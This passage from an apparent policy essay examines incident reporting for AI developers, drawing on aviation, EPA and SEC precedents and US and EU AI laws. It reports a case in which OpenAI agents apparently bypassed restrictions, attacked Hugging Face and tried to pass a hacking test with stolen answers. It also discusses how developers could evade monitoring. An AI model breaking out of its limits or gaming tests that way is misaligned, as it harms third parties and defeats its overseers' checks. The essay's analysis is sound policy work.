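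Other changes besides immunity contributed to this increase. Reporting became compulsory at the same time, and the range of reportable events grew. Naviair also set up a department of six investigators, let controllers report electronically and told them what resulted from their reports. The figures would look much the same if the threat of a fine or the easier forms had caused most of the increase.

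The fall in reports after 1997 is more informative about confidentiality, because Denmark had not yet introduced any of these other changes. A similar fall occurred in the Netherlands, where controllers' reporting halved after the authorities prosecuted three of them in 2000 over a 1998 runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, according to FlightGlobal. There was no comparison group in either case, but in both countries people reported less when reporting became more dangerous. Together with the rise in Denmark after 2001, this is fairly good evidence that fear had kept reports down.

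### Why more reports need not mean more harm

Reports from Danish controllers rose 65-fold in a year mostly because controllers began reporting smaller problems that nobody had been reporting. Before the law, they had apparently reported only losses of separation, which other people or radar recordings could reveal anyway. Afterwards, losses of separation made up only about 5 percent of their reports.

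This would have made the number of reports useless as a trigger. If Denmark had restricted air traffic after 30 controller reports in a year, reports would not have reached that limit in the year before the law. In the year after, they would have reached it in about 11 days, with no evidence that flying had become more dangerous. An AI safe harbor that brought out hidden incidents could set off a count-based trigger in the same way. A regulator would have to reset the trigger after introducing the safe harbor, or base it on something that did not depend on developers' willingness to report.

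Serious events are a better guide because they are harder to hide, but their numbers can also rise when reporting improves. Losses of separation roughly tripled in Naviair's figures, which probably means that controllers had been hiding at least half of them, unless flying became more dangerous. FlightGlobal reports that an official at Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, believed that controllers left more than ten incidents unreported for each one they reported. Naviair's figures make that impression more plausible.

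Reports can eventually show that safety has improved. Early Danish reports pointed to a risk of runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. In autumn 2002, the regulator began a campaign to prevent them. Christensen's chart shows 23 incursions in private aviation in 2002, 52 in 2003 and then a steady fall to 9 in 2006.

The campaign probably caused much of the initial rise by teaching pilots what to report. The later fall is more likely to be real, because Denmark was still receiving about as many reports overall. But pilots may have lost interest in reporting incursions as the campaign faded. Incursions were also concentrated at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, so a change in traffic there could have affected the numbers. The fall is the most specific sign of a safety benefit in the Danish record, but it is weak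 evidence for the law as a whole.

### Whether wrongdoers escape

Immunity will sometimes spare people who deserve punishment. How often this happens depends on what share of unsafe acts are blameworthy. The psychologist James Reason, in a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's report, roughly estimates 10 percent, based on the experience of several aviation organizations. Programs can exclude most blameworthy acts by refusing to protect sabotage, drunkenness and recklessness.

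Immunity also prevents less punishment than it seems to, because most of the people it protects would otherwise go unreported and escape both punishment and correction. Danish authorities could not have punished controllers for the hundreds of events that nobody reported before 2001. Once the law protected reporters, the regulator learned what had gone wrong, and employers could retrain people or remove them from duty.

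Protecting those who report has the greatest downside when the authorities would have found out anyway. The US aviation system waives the penalty for a pilot who reported in time, even if the FAA discovered the violation independently. This makes the promise simple and easy to trust, but some pilots will escape penalties they would otherwise have received. The US environmental policy described below is stricter, because a company must come forward before the regulator would probably have discovered the violation.

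Separating honest mistakes from blameworthy ones is also difficult. New Zealand's aviation regulator decided to treat recklessness, but not ordinary negligence, as punishable. However, the Global Aviation Information Network reports that the regulator did not expect to fully convince pilots and airlines, because the country's aviation law still allowed punishment for carelessness. The regulator's leniency depended on how its director chose to apply the law. AI developers would have the same reason to doubt a regulator's informal assurance of leniency.

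### Why a company is different from a pilot

Waiving a suspension for a pilot who misheard an instruction creates no incentive to delay, because a pilot usually gains nothing from an honest mistake and shares the danger with the passengers. But a company may earn money from an unsafe product until someone makes it stop, so protection that let a developer keep operating a faulty model could reward the developer for delay.

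The regulator can also fix many aviation hazards without knowing who reported them. If several pilots confuse two taxiways, the airport can repaint the signs. But a regulator has to know which AI model is dangerous to apply safeguards to it. Removing the developer's name would prevent this, and might not provide much anonymity anyway, since there are so few leading developers that the details of an incident could identify the company.

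The aviation systems separate the report from any penalty for the person who made it, whereas an if-then commitment based on incidents deliberately ties the report to a burden on the developer. The aviation record therefore supports removing penalties that don't protect anyone, but it doesn't show that organizations will report honestly when a report triggers expensive safeguards.

The closest AI equivalent of a pilot is an individual employee. A rule could prevent a developer from firing an engineer who reported an incident, while still requiring the developer to restrict the model. The engineer would be protected much like a Danish controller, and users would still benefit from the safeguards. But the developer could still discourage the report in other ways, such as giving engineers less time to read logs.

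### Lower fines for polluters that come forward

Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company can avoid part of its fine by finding, disclosing and correcting a violation. The policy can eliminate the part based on the seriousness, or gravity, of the violation, but the agency may still collect the part that recovers the money the company saved by breaking the law.

To avoid all of the gravity-based fine, a company must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program. It must then disclose the violation within 21 days, normally correct it within 60, prevent it from recurring and cooperate with the agency. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation by chance gets a 75 percent reduction. The agency also will not recommend criminal prosecution if the company meets the relevant conditions.

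The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that cause serious harm and violations found through monitoring that the law requires. The 21 days begin when any employee has a reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so managers can't delay the deadline by keeping themselves uninformed. If OpenAI staff did discover the agents on the German wiki on June 21, 2026, a similar rule for AI would have required disclosure by July 12. The public learned of the incident on September 4.

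Participation grew but remained small compared with the number of regulated facilities. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) reports that about 1,500 of the 1.1 million facilities the agency regulated disclosed violations in 2005. Among disclosures from 2001 to 2005 with available data, 97 percent led to a complete waiver of penalties.

Most of what companies disclosed in the early years was minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared cases under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with those from ordinary enforcement. The fines in the table are averages before any discount under the policy.

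| | Disclosed under the policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 (agency cases); $527,236 (court cases) |

In 1998 an agency newsletter described 600 violations that companies had disclosed. The telephone company GTE apparently accounted for 511 of them, because it had not told local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 of its sites.

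Fines were generally lower for disclosed violations than for others, even among violations of the same law. But fines measure severity imperfectly because they also depend on factors such as how much a company saved. Stafford notes that the mix of disclosures later shifted somewhat and that the agency's database lacked enough information to repeat the comparison.

### Why the serious violations stayed hidden

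The structure of the discount may explain part of the difference. Suppose a company would owe a fine *F* if caught, of which a share *x* reflects gravity, and the agency has a probability *p* of finding the violation without help. With a full waiver of the gravity-based part, the company owes *F*(1 − *x*) if it discloses and expects to pay *pF* if it stays silent. Disclosure is cheaper when

*p* > 1 − *x*.

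In GTE's case, the gravity-based part was $2.38 million and the savings were only $52,264, so *x* was about 0.98. Disclosure was cheaper if the agency had more than about a 2 percent chance of finding the violation. If a factory would instead owe $1 million for running without pollution controls, and $800,000 of that was money it had saved, disclosure would spare it only $200,000. The factory would expect to save money by disclosing only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 80 percent. Pfaff and colleagues suggest that emissions violations often resemble the factory's, but they lacked the data to test this.

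Letting companies keep what they saved by breaking the rules would make disclosure more attractive but would also reward violations. Pfaff and colleagues give the example of a company that knows the agency inspects its smokestack every December. The company could turn off its pollution controls in January, claim to discover the problem in November and keep the savings. A safe harbor for AI developers could have the same flaw if it let a developer run a profitable but unsafe model for months and then report it without losing any of the revenue.

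Another explanation is that companies had little reason to use the policy for violations that caused serious harm, because it excluded those violations from its discount. The record therefore can't show how companies would respond to an offer that covered serious violations. Companies may also have disclosed paperwork violations to draw attention away from worse ones. Pfaff and colleagues raise this possibility but have no direct evidence for it.

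This record would be discouraging for a regulator who wanted to use disclosures to decide when an AI model needed safeguards. Developers could report many small faults while keeping quiet about the few that would justify a restriction.

### What disclosers did next

Toffel and Short instead asked whether companies that disclosed violations behaved better afterwards. If the policy made companies look harder for problems, it could have reduced pollution even though their first disclosures were minor.

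*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industries that had the same recent history of inspections, violations and enforcement. In the five years after disclosure, inspections of the disclosing facilities were more than twice as likely to find no violation, relative to the comparison group. This must mean that the odds doubled, because about 85 percent of inspections already found none. Doubling the odds would raise that share to about 92 percent.

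Toffel and Short acknowledge that inspectors may have been more lenient toward companies that had come forward. Their 2008 study therefore examined the number of toxic releases from abnormal events such as tank ruptures, a measure that did not depend on inspectors' judgment. It also separated facilities with clean records over roughly the previous two years from those with recent violations. The table shows changes after disclosure relative to similar facilities that did not disclose.

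| | All facilities | Clean records | Recent violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal toxic releases | −20% | −23% | No significant change |
| Inspections | −17% | −23% | No significant change |

Disclosing facilities had about 0.35 fewer abnormal releases a year, compared with an earlier average of 1.7 among the facilities in this part of the study. Companies reported these releases themselves, so a facility could have improved its figures by reporting less. But a facility that had started looking harder would probably have found more releases, and its real improvement would then be larger than the study measured.

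In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) again concluded that companies that disclosed violations improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. This is moderately good evidence, but the matching could not account for every difference between companies. A company that had just hired a better environmental manager might disclose old violations and prevent new leaks even if the policy caused neither.

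The two lines of research are compatible because a company that sets up audits can find and disclose a missing form and also prevent a tank from leaking. Pfaff and colleagues show that the disclosures were a poor guide to the worst violations. Toffel and Short show that disclosers with good records tended to become safer, so disclosure appears to have helped most at companies that were already of least concern.

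The benefits may not have extended to companies in general. An earlier study by Stafford, which her 2008 article cites, found that the federal policy had no significant effect on overall compliance with hazardous waste rules. In her 2008 model, leniency could also backfire, because a company that earns fewer inspections by disclosing accidental violations may find it easier to get away with deliberate ones. Toffel and Short found that inspectors did make fewer visits to companies that disclosed violations, but only if those companies had clean records.

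Toffel and Short also cite other research showing that companies were more likely to disclose after recent inspections or enforcement, or when the agency had singled them out for scrutiny. This fits the economic theory that reduced penalties encourage disclosure only when there is a real chance of being caught. An AI safe harbor without inspections or other outside evidence would probably attract few serious disclosures.

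### Paying insiders to tell

A regulator can make exposure more likely by paying employees to report what their company is hiding. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on financial markets, does this under a program that Congress created in 2010. An insider who voluntarily provides original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected.

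Insiders can report anonymously through a lawyer, and the law prohibits employers from retaliating against those who report to the SEC. An insider who took part in the wrongdoing can still be punished, even after receiving a reward. The rules generally exclude compliance staff and internal auditors from rewards if they learned about the violation through their work, with exceptions such as when they told their superiors at least 120 days earlier.

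The SEC's whistleblower program received about 3,000 tips in fiscal year 2012, its first full year, and more than 18,000 in fiscal 2023. In 2023 the SEC announced an award of almost $279 million to one person. These figures show that many people are willing to report, but not whether fraud fell. Tip counts are also easily distorted; in fiscal 2024, two people submitted more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips.

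The worked example from the economic models shows how such payments could affect an AI developer. In it, a developer that has found an incident stays silent, because reporting costs 30 while a 20 percent chance of losing 100 costs only 20 on average. Now suppose ten employees know about the incident, and the offer of a reward gives each of them an independent 5 percent chance of telling the regulator. The chance of exposure rises to

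1 − 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.52.

Hiding now costs 52 on average, so the developer does better by reporting. Each of the ten employees who know is unlikely to talk, but the chance that at least one will is higher. If only three people know, the chance of exposure is 31 percent and reporting still costs slightly less than hiding. If only two know, the chance falls to 28 percent and the developer hides the incident.

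Rewards give a company a reason to restrict information to a few people. This could make the company less safe, because engineers can't fix a fault they haven't heard of. The motive would also be hard to prove, since companies have legitimate reasons to limit access to security investigations.

### When rewards make it safer not to know

A company can avoid the risk that employees will report what they know by making sure that nobody investigates. Pfaff and colleagues point out that a polluter may prefer not to learn that a smokestack filter is broken even when the repair would be cheap.

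Rewards can also lead the developer in the worked example to stop monitoring when early repair is worth 10 per incident. Without rewards, the developer looks for incidents and hides them, because this costs 3 and not looking costs 4. With rewards and ten potential informants, looking and hiding costs 9.4, and looking and reporting costs 5. Not looking still costs 4, so the developer stops monitoring, as it did under the concealment penalty.

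But employees can also report that their company is not looking for incidents. They may know that nobody reads the logs, that a manager rejected a request for monitors or that colleagues ignored an alert. If, for a developer that doesn't look, such reports raise the chance of the 100 loss from 20 percent to more than 25 percent, looking and reporting becomes the option with the lowest expected loss.

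Rewards would work this way only if failing to monitor were itself a violation. The SEC's rewards depend on money collected through enforcement, so an equivalent AI program would pay nothing for a tip about unread logs if developers had no duty to read them. With such a duty, an employee could earn a reward for reporting the unread logs without having found a hidden incident. The regulator would still need a way to investigate the tip, and the penalty for poor monitoring would have to be large enough for a percentage of it to persuade someone to report.

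Excluding compliance staff from rewards also affects whether companies want to look for incidents. If everyone hired to search for incidents could collect a reward for going straight to the regulator, a developer might hire fewer of them. Making these employees report internally first makes this less likely and gives the company time to come forward. But it also delays reports to the regulator from the people most likely to understand the logs, and 120 days is a long time to leave a dangerous model in use. A rule for AI could shorten the wait or remove it when people are in immediate danger.

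## What AI laws and proposals do about the incentive

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require AI developers to report some incidents, but none automatically restricts a model in response. The reports inform officials, who may act under other powers. Developers still have other reasons to avoid disclosing incidents, such as the risk of lawsuits, and the laws do little to make them look for incidents. If a regulator tied restrictions to these reports, it would be relying on rules that developers can already satisfy while filing very few reports.

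### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. New York then rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act along the same lines, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois followed with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three cover developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They define a "critical safety incident" identically, as any of four events:

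- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

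A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with certain weapons, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty begins | 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
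| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering an incident | Determining that one occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A developer there could delay the deadline by leaving an investigation unfinished. The "reasonable belief" wording in New York and Illinois makes this harder, but the deadline still depends on what the developer has learned, and a developer that never opens its logs learns no facts that could support such a belief. None of the three laws has an equivalent of the aviation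 rule that starts the reporting period when a pilot should have known.

The laws come closest to requiring monitoring by making large developers publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The laws don't specify what share of activity to monitor, how long to keep logs or how quickly to investigate an alert. This gives developers a reason to promise little, because a developer that promises to review all its logs but reviews only 90 percent is in breach, while one that promises to review 5 percent and does so complies.

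The fines are small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, and New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size takes in $3 million in a little over two days. In the worked example above, a developer would report an incident it had found only if the penalty for concealing it exceeded $50 million.

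Enforcement also depends on someone noticing violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 gives special protection to employees who manage the risk of critical incidents, but it doesn't pay them for reporting problems. New York dropped whistleblower protections and outside audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

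Illinois will require an outside audit, but this duty and the duty to publish a framework start a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks, while the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor would therefore examine whether the developer followed its own process for finding incidents, but would not have to establish whether it reported every incident it found. The audit could still be valuable, because the other two states have no routine check on whether developers look for incidents.

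The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under the system that failed in Gujarat. Illinois prohibits either party from having a financial interest in the other and bans fees that depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient even with a fixed fee, and the law doesn't require anyone to repeat the auditor's checks.

### Europe, China and the developers' own rules

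According to Gomez and colleagues, all four categories of "serious incident" in the EU AI Act require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. A code of practice supplements the Act for developers that sign it. They must report an incident within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit.

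The code requires developers to do more to find incidents than the state laws do. Signatories must track news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents. This makes it harder for a developer to claim it didn't know about a widely reported harm. These requirements help less when an agent's misconduct is visible only in the developer's logs.

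China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to requiring a correction after an incident. According to the same summary, providers must remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. This requirement applies to illegal content, such as material the government censors, and doesn't count incidents toward a threshold. But a provider that finds such content may have to change its model as well as file a report, so it has some reason not to search too hard.

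The Future of Life Institute also reviewed the leading Western developers in late 2025 and found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Companies that had promised to notify governments would do so based on a model's capabilities. Anthropic, for example, would tell the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level. OpenAI has since adopted the incident section and disclosure procedure described above, but neither specifies how many incidents would lead to restrictions on a model.

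Developers do restrict models after incidents even without such a rule. OpenAI told the institute that it withdrew a GPT-4o update after finding that the update made the model overly flattering. OpenAI's rule about pausing an activity after the most severe alerts, described above, is also close to an incident trigger. The alert itself leads to the pause, so hiding the incident from outsiders would not prevent the pause, but setting the monitor to produce fewer severe alerts would.

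### Why the Hugging Face breach may not have been reportable

Even an incident as prominent as the Hugging Face breach may fall outside these laws. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, analyzed the states' shared definition. Only California's law was in force in July, but the analysis applies to all three laws because the wording is identical.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena divide that category into three conditions, and the breach would have to meet all three.

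One condition is that the agents deceived OpenAI. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public did not know in July whether they had tried to hide this. A talk by OpenAI staff in August made deception harder to establish. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that concealment was not the main problem, because some of the agents' written reasoning apparently acknowledged that their actions were illegitimate.

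The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition because, as far as they knew, OpenAI had not designed its hacking test to provoke an attack on a real company.

They think the hardest condition to meet is the remaining one, that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Better hacking ability raises the potential for harm, but so do most improvements in AI, and this breach was far from causing mass injury. A reasonable counterargument is that the laws list a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents carried out that kind of attack, though with limited damage.

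Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law is unclear, not that OpenAI was exempt. They mainly object that the definition is circular. A developer must report only if a model was deceptive and a risk has grown, but officials need the report to judge whether either is true.

Officials would also have learned little from a mandatory report. The developer has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. It doesn't have to explain how hard it was for the agents to escape, how long detection took or whether staff had seen similar incidents before, as they had in this case almost eight weeks earlier. New York's law lets its agency write regulations to demand more information after an incident, which may be one of the law's more useful provisions.

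European law has a similar gap. Küsters notes that the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and that its incident duties for the most capable models apply to models already on the market. Developers run their most demanding tests before release, often with safeguards turned off, so the exemption covers some of the activity most likely to produce a serious incident.

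Arnold and Llerena also warn against requiring developers to report the results of their risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for the assessments. A company can then avoid an alarming report by testing less rigorously or not at all. SB 53 partly has this problem. Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Their frameworks must describe how they assess this risk, so skipping assessments altogether could be a violation, but each developer decides how thorough to be.

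Suppose one developer spends two months trying to make its agents break out of a test environment, succeeds, and sends the state a worrying summary. Another runs a short automated test, finds nothing, and sends a reassuring one. An official who compares the two summaries will draw the wrong conclusion about which developer's agents are safer. Patients can be misled in the same way when they compare hospitals' recorded clot rates, because hospitals that scan more often find more clots.

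### Incidents that the definitions miss

Gomez and colleagues looked for more general flaws by testing a set of reporting criteria on ten incidents, including an AI-assisted espionage campaign and psychological harm to chatbot users. One flaw is that laws usually require a report only after harm is confirmed. A developer may see someone copy its model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them. Under SB 53, the theft becomes reportable only when someone is hurt. (The definition Gomez and colleagues quote also counts property damage, but it comes from the law's whistleblower provisions.) By contrast, international health rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

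The state laws are also flawed because they assess each event separately. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 unrelated conversations, they would probably not require a report, because their threshold of 50 people applies to a single incident. European financial regulation handles this better by making firms count computer failures with the same cause together. It also uses thresholds that a firm can measure, such as whether a failure affected more than 10 percent of users.

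Experience with data breaches suggests that such gaps affect what companies report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach notification, so companies did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. The paper cites a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. The fall could have other causes, but it is some evidence that a better definition can reduce harm as well as increase reporting.

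Proposals differ on how broad the definitions should be. Arnold and Llerena would broaden them to include unexpected events, signs of dangerous capability and security failures, whether or not anyone was harmed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for narrow, precise definitions, with near misses reported through separate voluntary channels. The Forum warns that broad mandatory rules would bury important reports among trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. It represents Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large developers, which would benefit from narrow reporting duties.

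Both positions have merit, depending on what a report leads to. If a developer has to do little more than write the report, a broad definition barely discourages detection. If reports lead to restrictions on a model, a broad definition gives the developer a reason to avoid finding many more events. Arnold and Llerena allow for this by reserving the narrow categories for more burdensome duties. A law could require reports on a wide range of events and base restrictions on a much smaller set.

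### Lawsuits and written records

The founder of the AI Incident Database hoped from the start that companies would contribute their own records to a shared pool, but eight years later they mostly have not. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames product liability law. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Plaintiffs' lawyers hope to obtain frank internal accounts of how a product hurt someone, so the companies that best understand AI failures have good reason not to write them down.

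McGregor observes that many companies instead collect user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident". This lowers the share classified as incidents in the first section's identity, even if engineers know about every fault and repair it. A trigger that relied on companies' own labels would then miss most incidents. The rule would have to define which events count, so that an agent's break-in is included even if the company has filed it as a bug.

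McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This might get more faults fixed, but it would probably leave regulators and injured people with less evidence.

The argument rests on McGregor's experience rather than on measurements of what companies write down. Wei and Heim cite related research finding that firms may deliberately keep less documentation when they fear litigation, and a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Survey answers are weak evidence of behavior, and a physician's personal liability differs from a company's. Still, the evidence is consistent with the direction of the effect McGregor describes.

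The state laws offer little protection against this problem. All three exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so journalists can't get the reports from the state, but a plaintiff can still demand the developer's own records in a lawsuit.

### Remedies, and the case against leniency

A safe harbor for AI developers would have to specify what it protects them from. The state laws don't fine a developer for having an incident. A report could reveal that the developer broke its own safety framework, which can bring a fine of up to $1 million in California, but waiving such a small fine would change few decisions. Lawsuits are a larger concern. Blocking them would encourage reporting but leave people injured by the model unable to sue. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court while letting plaintiffs obtain the logs and use them to prove the harm.

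The case against going further is fairly strong. Leniency reduces the consequences of an incident for the developer, which weakens its reason to prevent one. Reporting requirements may also help partly by deterring careless practices. Wei and Heim report Kesari's estimate that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent, possibly for this reason. A generous safe harbor could remove that deterrent. The developers that disclosed incidents in 2026 did so without a safe harbor, once outsiders had begun to find the incidents.

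A safe harbor would be easiest to defend if only developers that met a monitoring standard could claim it, and if it left the safeguards for users in place.

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and pool their reports, so that no company suffers for finding problems early. The state laws already require anonymized, pooled summaries to be published each year, but the agencies know who sent each report. This arrangement would suit a system in which reports trigger safeguards, since the regulator could still identify the model to restrict.

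Arnold and Llerena cite the view of METR, the AI evaluator, that regular reports save time and avoid pressure to rush assessments just before a release. Regular reports also make it riskier for a developer to stay silent about incidents. If it must report every quarter how many logs it searched and what it found, it can only claim to have found nothing by saying so in writing, and SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But a quarter is too long to wait when an attack is under way, so Arnold and Llerena would keep rapid notices for the most severe incidents.

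Collecting reports from third parties reduces dependence on the developer. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim describe how the US aviation authorities learn about aircraft striking birds and other wildlife. One central system supplies most of the reports, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic employees filed 7 percent of all the reports and added details to another 7 percent. Under the state AI laws, agencies also accept reports from the public, but they must review only those from developers and "may" review the rest. This is a weak commitment, given that outsiders found many of the incidents in 2026.

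Wei and Heim note that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability well, because the threat of a penalty discourages the candor that learning requires. They suggest that separate systems may be necessary, and that people may have more trust in a body without regulatory powers. But when US railroads got a confidential reporting system modeled on aviation's and also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers might be equally reluctant, because they compete fiercely and have almost no unions to help run such a program.

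Outside researchers can also report flaws, which are weaknesses in a model that could lead to harm but haven't yet. A federal bill from June 2026, summarized in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would support this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set up a voluntary program for reporting and tracking flaws, with common definitions and a national database. A competing bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require certain developers to report to the secretary of commerce.

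One advantage of flaw reports is that outsiders can often repeat the test. But outsiders can't test models that a developer uses only internally, such as the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face breach. McGregor supports H.R. 9333 partly because voluntary reporting and shared definitions are politically achievable, but the bill would put little pressure on a reluctant developer.

### Revising one trigger

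Several of these remedies are more useful in combination. A hypothetical rule might restrict access to a model after three confirmed cases of serious cyber misuse in a quarter. That wording lets the developer decide how hard to search, which cases are serious and when a case is confirmed. The developer could avoid the restriction by delaying confirmation of the third case until the next quarter.

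The word "misuse" also leaves a gap, because it suggests a person using the model to attack someone, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Restricting customers' access would have made no difference, since customers didn't have the model. The rule should therefore count attacks by the developer's own agents and allow restrictions on internal use.

The first addition is a minimum monitoring requirement, so that a developer can no longer keep its incident count low simply by not looking for incidents. The developer must monitor all activity in which a model can use tools, keep the logs for a year and investigate severe alerts within ten days. Inspectors plant 20 simulated attacks in the logs, and the developer has to find at least 16.

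The planted attacks also let the regulator adjust the reported count for attacks the developer missed. A developer that reports two real cases but finds only a quarter of the planted ones probably had about eight real ones, while a developer that reports three and finds three quarters probably had about four. With so few cases these estimates are rough, and a developer that reports none still gets an estimate of zero. The developer also decides how to classify what it finds, so it could call a break-in minor or unconfirmed, or combine three attacks into one "campaign".

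To prevent this, an outside body counts the cases. The regulator chooses and pays the body, and a second reviewer rechecks some of its decisions, as in the Gujarat trial. The body examines a random sample of logs, accepts reports from victims and security companies, and dates each case by when the attack happened. The developer therefore doesn't control how cases are labeled or dated. But it still supplies most of the evidence, and the third case still triggers the entire restriction, so a developer with two cases on record has a strong reason to lose a log or withhold a file.

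Safeguards that tighten gradually reduce that temptation. A developer might have to verify the identity of people using the model for security work after one case, add human review of suspicious sessions after two, and limit security functions to approved users after three. In the worked example, hiding a known incident costs the developer 20 on average, because outsiders may expose it. If three cases have occurred and the third triggers a restriction costing 30, hiding one case saves 30, so the developer hides it. If that 30 is instead split into steps of 5, 10 and 15 over the three cases, hiding one saves only 15, so the developer reports all three.

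A single catastrophic attack should still trigger the strictest safeguards immediately, because gradual steps would leave a very dangerous model in use. Gradual steps also give every counted case some consequence, so employees may avoid writing up attacks that nearly succeeded for fear that they will be counted.

The rule therefore needs a protected channel through which developers and their employees can report near misses, meaning blocked or failed attacks, to a body with no enforcement powers. These reports don't count toward the trigger, and the regulator can't use them to impose fines. Staff then have less reason to suppress early warnings. A developer could pass off a successful attack as a near miss, so protection ends if the outside body finds that the attack succeeded. A developer with poor monitoring may still send nothing to either channel, and it may prefer to pay if the only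 penalty for not meeting the minimum monitoring standard is a modest fine.

Default safeguards address the incentive to avoid detecting incidents. A developer that finds too few of the attacks inspectors plant, or can't produce its logs, faces the same restrictions as one with three confirmed cases until it passes a new test. A developer with three cases therefore gains nothing by failing to detect them. This depends on inspectors changing the planted attacks often, because a developer could otherwise tune its monitors to recognize the tests and miss real attacks.

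The revised rule still can't count attacks that leave no trace in the developer's logs, such as attacks by someone running a stolen copy of the model. It also doesn't suit models whose weights anyone can download. Developers of these models can't monitor what users do with their own copies, so the developers would never meet the monitoring floor, and a restriction imposed after release couldn't recall the copies. For those models, a regulator would have to rely on tests before release.
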